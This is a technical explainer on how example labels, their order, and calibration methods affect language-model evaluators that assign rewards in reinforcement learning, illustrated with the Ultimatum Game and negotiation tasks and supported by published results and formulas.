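A common idealisation makes the role of the default explicit. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat in-context learning as inference about which known task produced the examples. Call the percentage rule $A$ and the fixed-amount rule $B$. If $x_n$ is the behaviour in example $n$ and $y_n$ its label, then

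$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid \text{examples})}{P(B \mid \text{examples})} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_n \ln\frac{P(y_n \mid x_n, A)}{P(y_n \mid x_n, B)}.$$

The first term on the right is the evaluator's preference between the two rules before it sees any examples. The sum is the evidence from the labels. Both rules give each of the four splits the same label, so each split adds $\ln 1 = 0$ and the preference doesn't change. Adding more splits of this kind wouldn't change it either.

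Suppose the evaluator starts with odds of four to one in favour of the percentage rule, and under either rule each example has a 10% chance of being mislabelled. The four splits don't change those odds. The probability of "yes" for rejecting \$20 out of \$100 is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a parser turns it into a reward of 1. The second user gets the wrong reward despite labelling every example correctly.

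One more example can correct this, if the user picks the right one. If the second user adds the \$100 split to the prompt and labels the rejection "no", the probability of the percentage rule falls from 0.80 to 0.31, because that label is nine times as likely under the fixed-amount rule. A second example of the same sort lowers it to 0.05. If mislabelling is impossible, the single split rules out every percentage limit, because the responder should have taken 20% here but refused 20% of \$30. If the first user had labelled the same rejection "yes", it would have ruled out every fixed limit, because the other splits already require the responder to take \$20. Neither label determines the exact limit.

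A fair split of \$60 would have been an equally truthful example, but it would have taught the evaluator nothing about which rule applies. Randomly drawn examples often have this problem. If one split in ten distinguishes the two rules, a random set of ten will contain no such split about 35% of the time.

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give a simple example of the same problem in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*. A prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris leaves unclear whether the answer for the USA is Washington or New York, because Tokyo and Paris are both capitals and largest cities. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul makes the answer New York, since neither city is a capital. They also point out that replacing one example in an ambiguous prompt may be enough to switch the answer.

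### What models choose when examples are ambiguous

The calculation assumes that the evaluator weights each label correctly. Real models have strong biases about which feature of a case matters, and for some features, labels that contradict the bias have little effect.

Si, Friedman and colleagues measured this in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), using text-davinci-002, the same model that Kwon and colleagues used as their evaluator. In one test, all the reviews labelled 1 were positive film reviews and all those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic. The researchers put 16 such examples in the prompt and asked the model to label reviews where the two features disagree, such as a positive restaurant review. They repeated the test with other features in place of topic.

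Then they tried to steer the model away from sentiment by replacing half of the examples with ones that separate the two features, writing an instruction that names the feature to use, or adding a sentence to each example to explain its label. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that the model classified by the intended feature instead of sentiment.

| Intended feature | Ambiguous examples | Half the examples separate the features | Instruction | Explanations |
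|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 |
| Length of review | 1.4 | 23.9 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9 | 2.0 | about 15 | 49.5 |

With ambiguous examples, the model went by sentiment almost every time. Eight separating examples switched it to topic but barely moved it toward punctuation. On the log-odds scale, they shifted the answers by about 7.5 for topic and 0.8 for punctuation. These figures are only roughly comparable with the calculation above because they use shares of answers rather than option probabilities. Si and colleagues suggest that features unrelated to meaning are harder for the model to recognise. An example that logically settles which feature to use may therefore fail, because the evaluator also has to notice that feature.

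Steering was easier where the model had no strong initial bias. For comments that might be toxic, text-davinci-002 relied on toxicity in 46% of ambiguous cases and on the competing feature in 54%. Separating examples raised its use of the competing feature to 68%, and explanations raised it to 87%.

Different models can also favor different rules. Si and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 pairs of sentences whose labels could depend on genre or on whether the first sentence implied the second. The original version followed genre in 88.5% of test cases, while text-davinci-002, which had further training on following instructions, did so in 34.1%. A developer who upgrades the evaluator but keeps the prompt may therefore reward a different rule, even if both models agree with every example.

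These are old models, but a recent experiment with images suggests the same thing. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built pictures that contain evidence for two or three different objects, such as a photograph of one object with the name of another written across it. The model had to choose one object from a list of 16. They tried to direct it to a particular kind of evidence with either an instruction or five examples in the prompt.

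Without steering, Google's Gemma-4-12B relied on the written word in 6.6% of pictures. An instruction raised this to 98.7%, and five examples raised it to 39.1%. The 39.1% was one of the better results for examples, which had almost no effect on most kinds of evidence. Sometimes they had the wrong effect. When one object appeared above another, examples meant to favour the top object and examples meant to favour the bottom one both made the model pick the bottom one more than 90% of the time.

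The models in this experiment answered without writing out any reasoning first, and reasoning might help. The tests also don't show whether an evaluator would favor a percentage or a fixed amount. A user can find out by asking it about the \$100 split before training starts.

### Written criteria that leave the winner open

Written criteria can still leave the user's preference unclear if they conflict. Suppose a user asks for offers that are a fair share of the money and large enough to be worth having. An offer of \$20 out of \$100 fails the first criterion and arguably meets the second, and the user hasn't said which matters more.

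*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that compare two responses under such criteria. In one example, the question is how to get to campus. Response A meets two criteria by naming two travel options and mentioning the cost, and response B meets two others by picking a single option and being short. If A's criteria each have a weight of 0.35 and B's each have 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin.

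To make this exact, let $x_k$ be 1 if response A does better on criterion $k$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are level. The criteria support A only if

$$\sum_k w_k x_k > 0 \quad \text{for every allowed set of weights } w.$$

If some allowed weights on the criteria favour A and others favour B, the criteria don't determine a winner. Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for cases where a model picks one anyway without stating the priority it assumed.

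The first experiment tested whether models can decline to pick a winner when told to. The prompt stated which response had done better on each of five criteria, so the model did not have to judge that itself. The model was to declare a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and it was not allowed to weight the criteria or count how many each response had won. Six open models, run without reasoning, handled every clear case correctly. On 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

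Many of these verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the two responses. In the 577 that did not change, the models always picked the response that won on more criteria, even though the prompt forbade this. Counting criteria seems to be a common default when criteria conflict, at least in models of this size that do not reason.

The error nearly vanished with reasoning switched on, when three open models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 conflicting judgements. But a model can't deduce a priority that the user never stated. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the responses themselves and left out the rule for conflicts. It named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicting cases, and in 119 of those 176 it didn't indicate what priority it had assumed. When given the rule, it named no winner in any of the 400, so the problem came from the missing rule, not a lack of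 ability.

Stating the rule is not always enough, because the model also has to score the criteria. Four human raters had agreed that each pair in a set of real responses involved a conflict, but GPT-6.1-sol, with the rule in its prompt, still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements. In all 16, it had scored the criteria differently from the raters and found no conflict. The raters themselves can differ a lot in their scores. When Pan and colleagues applied one fixed rule to each rater's own scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall verdict in 0.6% of cases, compared with 28.8% when they used the other raters' average scores.

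An evaluator that may only answer "yes" or "no" cannot abstain when the examples and criteria leave a case open. The simplest remedy is to allow a third answer for such cases. The reward program could skip those episodes, as Kwon and colleagues did with unusable replies. The user could then label some of the skipped episodes and add them as examples, since they would tend to be the most useful ones.

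### How many examples is a description worth?

A user who can state the rule may not need many examples, as the single explained split in the Ultimatum Game showed. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measure this trade-off between descriptions and examples precisely for linear regression, where they can calculate everything.

The task there is a hidden list of $d$ numbers, $w$. Each example consists of $d$ random inputs $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and the goal is to predict $y$ for new $x$. A description is a guess at $w$. If it describes the right task, each hidden number lies within about $\tau$ of the guess, and the *precision* of the description is $c = 1/\tau^2$. The noise has variance 1, which sets the scale for $c$.

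The *effective sample size* of a description is the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by as much as the description does. Let $R_{\text{desc}}(n)$ be the expected squared error with the description and $n$ examples, and $R_{\text{base}}(t)$ the error with $t$ examples and no description. Then

$$\text{ESS}_n = t - n, \quad \text{where } t \text{ is the smallest number with } R_{\text{base}}(t) = R_{\text{desc}}(n).$$

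With a reliable description and no examples, the error is $d/c$. With $t$ examples, no description and very little prior knowledge, it is $d/(t-d-1)$. The two are equal when

$$t = c + d + 1.$$

A reliable description of precision 100 in five dimensions is therefore as informative as about 106 examples. The extra $d+1$ examples are needed because random inputs give more information about some directions of $w$ than others, so examples are a slightly inefficient way to cover them all.

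The picture changes if the description might be about the wrong task. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and no examples to check against. A predictor that trusts the description completely will sometimes be badly wrong, so the best policy is to scale the guess down by a factor $a$. If the description is perfectly precise whenever it is relevant, the error, as a fraction of the error with no information at all, is

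$$0.9\,(1-a)^2 + 0.1\,(1+a^2).$$

However exact the description is, at least 19% of the original error remains. This minimum occurs at $a = 0.9$. With five dimensions and the prior variance that Nguyen and colleagues use, about 4.7 examples reduce the error by the same amount, so the description is worth at most that many. Raising its precision from 1 to 100 increases its value only from 4.1 to 4.7 examples.

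Examples lift this cap because they provide evidence of whether the description is relevant. After 100 examples, the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5 examples. A partial description also becomes more valuable. One that specifies three of the five numbers is worth 3.2 examples at the start and 44 after 100 examples. The phrase about punishing selfish behaviour in Kwon and colleagues' prompts is a partial description.

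Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models properly use a description. They used a simpler task, in which the model reads a few noisy numbers and predicts the next one. The description states where the average probably lies and how certain that estimate is. They compared each model with the best possible predictor, for which the most precise description was as useful as 34.6 examples.

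The description in the prompt was as useful to the best predictor as 34.6 examples. Without reasoning, no model got a third of that value from it. With reasoning, four of the six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, came very close to the best predictor's error. When the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong, its value to the best predictor fell to 5.0 examples. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched that value with reasoning, but got the value of only about 1 example without it. This is a good reason to let an evaluator reason before it answers when its prompt combines a description with examples.

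The reason for the cap also applies to rewards, since without examples an evaluator can't tell whether an instruction is out of date or means something different to the user. The figures themselves don't apply, because an evaluator judges behaviour rather than estimating numbers, and users seldom give a precision or chance of error with their descriptions.

Tong and colleagues study unfamiliar instructions, such as those from users of Indian English who write "revert" to mean "reply", when a model may know the word mainly as "undo". They show that, under certain assumptions, enough examples will outweigh such an instruction, because the instruction's influence stays the same while the evidence from the examples keeps growing. This result applies as the number of examples becomes large, so it does not guarantee that four are enough.

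## How do the number and order of labels tilt the reward?

A label in the prompt can change the reward for unrelated behaviour. When most of the labels, or the last ones, are "yes", a language model tends to answer "yes" more often about every new case, good or bad. The effect was very strong in GPT-3. It is less consistent in newer models, and sometimes reversed, but an evaluator tested in 2026 still accepted far more wrong answers when three of its four examples were labelled "yes". The evidence comes from classification and grading experiments, none of which trained an agent.

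### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, identified three biases in how a model answers after reading examples:

- *Majority-label bias* is the tendency to give the answer that is most frequent among the examples.
- *Recency bias* is the tendency to give the answer of the examples nearest the end of the prompt.
- *Common-token bias* is the tendency to give answers that were common in the model's training text.

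*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) calls the first two biases contextual and the third, common-token bias, intrinsic to the model. A user can change the contextual biases by editing the examples, but common-token bias remains even when the prompt has no examples.

In the best-known experiment, the smallest GPT-3 model in the study read four film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, then labelled new sentences, half of them positive. When three positive examples came before one negative example, the model labelled nearly 90% of the new sentences negative. Majority-label bias alone would have pushed it towards positive answers, so the position of the negative example outweighed the number of positive ones. Two positive examples followed by two negative ones also produced mostly negative answers.

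The same model also completed statements such as "Obama was born in" after reading four completed ones. It repeated one of the four answers in the prompt 50.2% of the time, although a repeat would have been correct only 24.7% of the time. It overused the answer from the first example by 8.5 percentage points, the second by 8.3, the third by 14.3 and the fourth by 16.1.

GPT-3 showed common-token bias when it sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics. It predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and across all the topics, how often it predicted a label correlated moderately (0.67) with how common the label was on the web.

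Zhao and colleagues found that these biases usually shift the model's probabilities but leave much of the useful information intact. With one film-review prompt, the model assigned high positive probabilities to too many sentences, so the usual threshold of 0.50 classified many negative ones as positive. Raising the threshold to 0.68, or 0.75 on the log-odds scale, brought accuracy to 94%. This figure measures how well the probabilities separated the two classes, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find the threshold, so a user without labelled test cases might not do as well.

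### What a tilt does to the reward

If the bias is a pure shift, it adds the same amount to the log-odds of every behaviour. Let $s(b)$ be the log-odds of "yes" that an unbiased prompt would give behaviour $b$, and let $t$ be the tilt. The evaluator's log-odds are then

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{yes} \mid b)}{1 - p(\text{yes} \mid b)} = s(b) + t.$$

The table below shows how a tilt of 3 in either direction affects three of the rejected offers from the invented \$10 game. Each cell gives the option probability of "yes", followed by the parsed reward in brackets.

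| Offer rejected | User's own verdict | No tilt | Tilt of +3 | Tilt of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$0.50 | yes | 0.99 (1) | 0.9995 (1) | 0.83 (1) |
| \$2.50 | yes | 0.60 (1) | 0.97 (1) | 0.07 (0) |
| \$4.50 | no | 0.08 (0) | 0.64 (1) | 0.004 (0) |

Without the tilt, all three parsed rewards are correct. A tilt toward "yes" makes the model reward the agent for turning down \$4.50, and a tilt toward "no" makes it withhold the reward for turning down \$2.50. The ranking of the three behaviours is the same in every column because the tilt adds the same constant to each.

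Models can reach a tilt of 3, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 20. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) measured the log-odds between two labels in models with 8 or 9 billion weights. When the log-odds for a prompt were above 3 or below −3, the model nearly always gave the same answer in at least 80% of cases, even though the cases were split evenly between the two classes.

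What the agent learns depends on how the rewards for its two actions compare. Suppose the untilted probability of "yes" is 0.90 when the responder accepts \$4.50 and 0.08 when the responder rejects it. A tilt of +3 raises these to 0.99 and 0.64. Parsed rewards are now 1 for both actions, so the agent has no reason to take the money. With option probabilities the agent still learns to accept, but the gap between the rewards shrinks from 0.82 to 0.36. With log-odds the gap stays at 4.64.

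So in a one-step game, a tilt that adds the same amount to every log-odds reward doesn't change which action is best. It can when the evaluator rewards every step and episodes differ in length. With a discount factor of 1, a tilt of +3 adds 30 to the return of a ten-step negotiation but only 15 to that of a five-step one, so the agent can gain by stalling. A tilt of −3 would favour ending the talks quickly.

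A tilt can also differ between kinds of case, and then even the ranking may be wrong. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) asked commercial models whether photographs showed malignant skin lesions. They kept the number of examples fixed but made the malignant label more common among examples from patients with one skin tone than among those from patients with another. This shifted the models' predictions towards malignant for the first group relative to the second, by up to 30 percentage points. Similarly, if most of the long negotiations among an evaluator's examples are labelled "yes", the evaluator may favour long negotiations regardless of what happened in them.

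### An evaluator with lopsided examples

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) is the most direct test of this effect on an evaluator. The evaluator, Llama-3.1-8B, compared a video model's answer to a question with the correct answer and accepted or rejected it. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the verdict was whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability, as with a parsed reward. The researchers changed the examples while keeping the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, and had people judge those answers too.

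| Labels among the four examples | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (two different sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdict | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three "yes" labels raised acceptance 20 to 30 points above the human level, but three "no" labels did not lower it. On the first dataset, the evaluator with mostly "yes" examples accepted 66 answers that people had rejected and rejected only 7 that people had accepted. With balanced examples, the two kinds of error were about equally common.

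Labelling accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On the first dataset, the evaluator agreed with people on 63.5% of the answers when most examples were "yes", and on 59% and 65.5% with the two balanced sets of examples. The mostly "yes" prompt led to fewer missed rewards but more false ones, so the total number of errors stayed about the same. Anyone checking an evaluator should therefore count false acceptances and false rejections separately.

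Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the effect runs in one direction because the evaluator already has a bias toward acceptance that "no" labels must first cancel. This doesn't fit well with their own figures, because with balanced examples the evaluator accepted about as many answers as people did. The asymmetry could also arise if "yes" and "no" labels shift the log-odds equally in opposite directions, but many rejected answers lay just below the threshold and few accepted ones lay just above it. The researchers did not record the log-odds, so their data can't show which explanation is correct.

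The result also comes from a single set of mostly "yes" examples, which had a different mix of question types from the other sets. A second experiment makes it more likely that the labels were responsible. With only one example in the prompt, measured acceptance was about 5 points higher on one dataset and 7 points higher on the other when the example was labeled "yes" than when it was labeled "no". But in that experiment, the example could also have influenced the answers being judged.

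### Prompts that show only good behaviour

People usually choose examples that illustrate what they want, so most of the labels are positive, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. If a user picks three stubborn negotiations and labels them all "yes", the word "no" never appears as an answer, and the label counts favour rewarding whatever comes next.

Kwon and colleagues always included both labels, but each of their negotiation prompts had three yes-or-no labels, so the split was always two to one. The evaluator still labelled 90% of negotiations correctly, so a mild imbalance doesn't necessarily ruin the reward.

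A prompt whose examples all have the same label would be a problem even for an unbiased evaluator. If every example is labelled desirable, the rule "every behaviour is desirable" fits them as well as the user's real rule does, so even a hundred good negotiations would not distinguish the two rules.

Real models can do much worse than a neutral reader. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models, which had no further training to follow instructions. The models were given eight examples and asked whether a new description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with between 51% and 86% when the labels were balanced.

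The largest of the six, Qwen3-8B, still classified 42% of the dogs correctly when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were. A single example with the opposite label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last, but had no effect when placed first. If a user has several good examples and one bad one, putting the bad one last to offset a tilt toward "yes" could therefore replace it with a tilt toward "no".

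Most evaluators are instruction-tuned models, and results for these were mixed. Liu found gaps of 52 to 87 points between one-label and balanced prompts in two of them with plain-text prompts. With the usual chat formatting, the gap in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shrank to 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with one-label prompts than with balanced ones. Two small models are too few to show the general effect of instruction tuning, but chat formatting clearly affects the gap.

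### How a model copies labels

Part of the explanation is how models look up labels in the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced this lookup in three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights, testing each step by altering or disabling parts of the network. The models sorted short sentences into two classes with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

1. At each label in the prompt, the model stores the label together with the class of the sentence before it.
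2. When it reaches the new sentence, about ninety attention heads in the upper layers look for labels whose sentences were of the same class and copy those labels.
3. About two dozen other heads, which the researchers call brakes, push against whichever label came last.

Recency bias starts in the second step. The copying heads favour later labels, giving the last label roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first. The brakes counter this bias. When Gao and Gao disabled 24 of them in Qwen3-4B, the model leaned toward whichever label came last. Disabling 24 random heads in the same layers affected its answers much less.

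The final layers also favour the most frequent label, which would contribute to majority-label bias, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the brakes.

On this account, two opposing effects partly cancel, leaving the recency bias a user sees. If their balance differs between models, some models could show little recency bias and others could overcorrect. The cancellation is also imperfect within a single model, where reordering the examples left the average result unchanged but moved the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the prompts.

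The account is well supported for the task the researchers studied. The main steps held in all three models, and the copying heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B had the same function in its instruction-tuned version. However, the prompts contained at most twelve short examples, and nobody has traced the same steps in an evaluator that reads whole negotiations.

Liu found that when all the examples in a prompt had the same label, the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B contained the right answer almost every time, even if that label was wrong for the case at hand. Later layers then replaced the right answer with the label from the examples. Substituting the model's internal values from a balanced prompt at five layers recovered 89% of the probability that the right answer had lost. An evaluator that answers "yes" to a bad episode may therefore have represented the correct verdict in its middle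 layers before later layers replaced it.

### Label counts in newer models

The leading commercial models of 2024 still had majority-label bias. In the medical experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted malignant lesions more often as the share of malignant examples rose, and the increase was almost linear. GPT-4o and Gemini behaved similarly when looking for collapsed lungs in X-rays, but Claude declined to answer too often to give a usable result.

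A model is sometimes right to follow the label counts. If a doctor draws the examples at random from a clinic's patients, the share labeled malignant is good evidence about the next patient. But a user picks an evaluator's examples by hand, so the share labeled good may not reflect how often good episodes occur. That rate also changes as the agent learns, so no fixed set of labels can match it throughout training.

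Other tests suggest that larger models and instruction-tuned models depend less on the majority label. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes this pattern in a family of language models tested on film reviews, using four examples with unbalanced labels.

Examples can still make a capable model more one-sided. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), GPT-4o sorted students into two groups by how they seemed to learn. With examples in the prompt, it recognised 112 of the 114 students in the larger group and none of the 39 in the smaller one. For another pair of learning styles, adding examples reversed its bias. These results alone don't show whether label counts, the choice of examples or something else caused these changes.

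Balancing the labels doesn't guarantee balanced answers either. Guo and Yuan gave five models eight examples with alternating labels, four of each kind, and changed only the words used as labels. With "yes" and "no", Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base answered "yes" to all 200 test cases. The other three, diffusion models that refine a whole passage over several steps, answered "yes" to close to half. With "strong" and "weak", all five models split their answers fairly evenly. These prompts contained only sentences and answers. An evaluator's prompt would normally include a question that gives "yes" a meaning, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

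Common-token bias doesn't explain these results well. When one label word was much more common than the other in ordinary text, the models favoured the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance. The word each model favoured before it saw any examples was a better guide, and matched the eventual direction in 33 of 45 cases. A user can therefore learn more about the likely tilt by asking the evaluator about a few behaviours with no examples in the prompt than by looking up how common the word "yes" is.

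In the same study, some models shifted in the opposite direction to the one majority-label and recency bias predict. When the labels alternated and the number of examples was odd, the prompt had one extra "true" label and ended with "true", so both biases should have made "true" more likely. But with longer prompts of this kind, Llama-3 answered "true" in only 28% to 44% of cases, compared with 79% to 91% when the number of examples was even. A user therefore can't safely correct for a bias by assuming its direction.

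### Order in newer models

*SMMILE* (Rieff, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that read both text and images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on medical questions with examples written mostly by doctors. All the models showed recency bias, and putting the most relevant example last improved performance by up to 71%. This is evidence that late examples have more influence in general, but it doesn't show that a final "yes" makes "yes" more likely, because the study varied the position of the most relevant example and did not count labels.

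Recency may have the largest effect on tasks where the model most needs examples. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) reports that order effects were 43% stronger on tasks where the model had little prior knowledge, though the comparison covered only eight task types. Applying a user's private threshold for an insulting offer would be such a task.

Newer or more capable models can still be sensitive to order. In *Order Matters* (2025), larger models were generally a little more stable, but OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was the most sensitive of the smaller ones. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found little sensitivity on classification, but on reasoning tasks order mattered more as the number of examples grew, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Both papers measured changes in accuracy, so neither shows whether models tended to answer with the last label.

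The order of events inside an episode can matter too. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, asked 15 recent models which of two classes was more common among up to 2,000 unlabelled items, such as short reviews. They varied the items' order and gave no labelled examples, so the experiment doesn't test label bias. The models were generally most accurate when items from the larger class came first, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro was 40 points less accurate with its worst order than with its best.

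The researchers also read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. An evaluator that gives one verdict on a long negotiation could make the same mistake and reward Alice for a stubborn opening she later abandoned.

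## Can the tilt be measured and removed?

A developer can easily remove a tilt that shifts every judgement by the same amount if they know its size and can read the evaluator's option probabilities. Estimating the size is harder. The average over recent cases works best in classification tests, but it is a poor fit for reinforcement learning because the agent keeps changing those cases. The experiments below all tested classification, and none trained an agent.

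### Asking about an empty case

Zhao and colleagues proposed a method called *contextual calibration*, which takes four steps:

1. Keep the examples and the question in the prompt, but put "N/A" where the description of the behaviour would go.
2. Record the option probabilities for this empty case.
3. For each real behaviour, divide the option probability of each answer by the probability that the same answer had in the empty case.
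4. Rescale the results so that they sum to one.

An empty case such as "N/A" gives no reason to prefer either answer, so an evaluator without a tilt should split its probability evenly. With one film-review prompt containing two examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Suppose an evaluator gives the empty case a 0.618 probability of "yes", and then scores a real behaviour at 0.60. Dividing each answer's probability by its empty-case probability gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.971 for "yes" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.047 for "no". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "yes" has a probability of 0.48, and the parsed reward changes from 1 to 0.

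With two answers, dividing and rescaling is the same as subtracting log-odds. If $p$ is the probability of "yes" for the behaviour, $c$ the probability for the empty case and $q$ the corrected probability, then

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

In the example this is 0.405 − 0.481 = −0.076. The correction has the same effect as raising the threshold for a reward from 0.5 to 0.618. The tilt and its correction both matter mainly for parsed rewards and for episodes with several steps.

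The correction can also do harm. In the invented \$10 game, the evaluator gave "yes" a probability of 0.60 for rejecting \$2.50, and the user agreed with that answer. Correcting the score to 0.48 would take away a reward the agent deserved. The method only helps if the answer for "N/A" measures the tilt that affects actual behaviours.

The correction usually helped in Zhao and colleagues' tests. They report gains of up to 30 percentage points, although some of their results are larger. For instance, when the biggest GPT-3 model sorted texts into 14 topics without examples, its accuracy rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. The smallest GPT-3 model, given four film-review examples, improved from 59.1% to 79.9%. There was little to gain when the model was already accurate, and the biggest model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.3% with eight film-review examples.

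The choice of empty input also affected accuracy. In one film-review test, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with random keystrokes. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs ("N/A", a mask marker and an empty string), which gave 79.0%. An evaluator's examples stay the same throughout training, so computing this average would take three extra calls in total.

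Evaluators that return a number can also be biased towards particular numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure this bias by asking the model for random numbers, with a description of the grading task in the prompt. They then use the measured bias to correct the probabilities of its scores.

### When "N/A" carries information

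Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found that "N/A" works badly when the model must compare two parts of a case. In one task, a model reads a question and a sentence and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. If both are "N/A", they match, and the model leans toward answering yes. Contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a smaller Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9% on this task. Across 13 tasks, its average accuracy fell from 66.2% to 62.4%, although the larger PaLM 2-L improved from 75.2% to 77.8%.

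Evaluator prompts often have this structure, since they describe an offer and a response, or a series of proposals. Suppose a developer replaces each of Alice's proposals in a negotiation with "N/A". Alice now makes the same proposal every time, which is the definition of stubborn in Kwon and colleagues' experiment. A high probability of "yes" would then be reasonable, and subtracting it would be a mistake.

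Testing with "N/A" also misses any tilt that comes from the vocabulary of the task. Fei, Hou and colleagues (*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, 2023) asked the open model GPT-J whether random English words were hateful or neutral, and it favored neither label. When the random words came from a dataset of tweets, it put the probability of "hate" at 0.95, although the dataset contained nearly as many neutral tweets as hateful ones. The researchers call this *domain-label bias*.

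Their remedy, *domain-context calibration*, replaces "N/A" with scrambled text. The developer draws random words from unlabelled cases until the text is as long as a typical case, and repeats this $M$ times. The average probability of each answer $y$ is

$$\bar P(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j),$$

and the corrected probability of $y$ for a real case is proportional to $P(y \mid \text{case}) / \bar P(y)$. Fei and colleagues used 20 texts. For the Ultimatum Game, one might read "responder \$4 keeps rejects the offers".

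Domain-context calibration improved average performance by 20% for GPT-J on 24 datasets and by 18% for GPT-3 on a smaller selection. For text-davinci-002, the evaluator Kwon and colleagues used, the average macro-F1 score (which gives every class equal weight) on three datasets of tweets was 58.5 without correction, 57.3 with contextual calibration and 71.9 with domain-context calibration. But calibrating with scrambled text doesn't solve the problem of paired inputs. On the question-and-sentence task, it lowered PaLM 2-S's result from 81.2% to 65.6%.

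### Averaging over real cases

Zhou and colleagues dropped artificial inputs altogether. Their *batch calibration* estimates the tilt from the evaluator's average answer to a batch of $M$ real cases:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(\text{yes} \mid b_i), \qquad \ln\frac{q(b)}{1-q(b)} = \ln\frac{p(b)}{1-p(b)} - \ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

Here $b_i$ is a behaviour in the batch, and $\bar p$ replaces the empty case's probability. Some versions average log-probabilities instead, as *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes. With two answers, that means subtracting the batch's average log-odds.

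The method raised average accuracy on the 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for PaLM 2-L. It needs no labels or extra calls, and about ten cases were enough for a good estimate. But it lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy by about 3 points on each of two paraphrase tasks. Zhou and colleagues also used labelled data to tune how much of the average to subtract, which added about one point.

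Batch calibration has a similar advantage over contextual calibration on newer models. *RBCorr* (2026) reports that it generally raised accuracy more for two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Guo and Yuan tried both methods on 45 combinations of model and label words where the answers were heavily one-sided despite balanced examples. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration balanced the answers in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36. In the other nine, the balanced answers were useless because what remained after the correction contained no information about the case.

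### A learning agent changes the average

Batch calibration treats a high average as a sign of bias. That is sensible for a test set in which the classes are about equally common, but training is meant to make good behaviour more common in an agent's episodes. The following argument is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

Suppose the evaluator has no tilt. The average probability of "yes" in a batch is 0.3 early in training, when the agent behaves badly, and 0.8 later, when it behaves well. The evaluator gives one behaviour a "yes" probability of 0.8 at both stages.

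| Stage of training | Batch average | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

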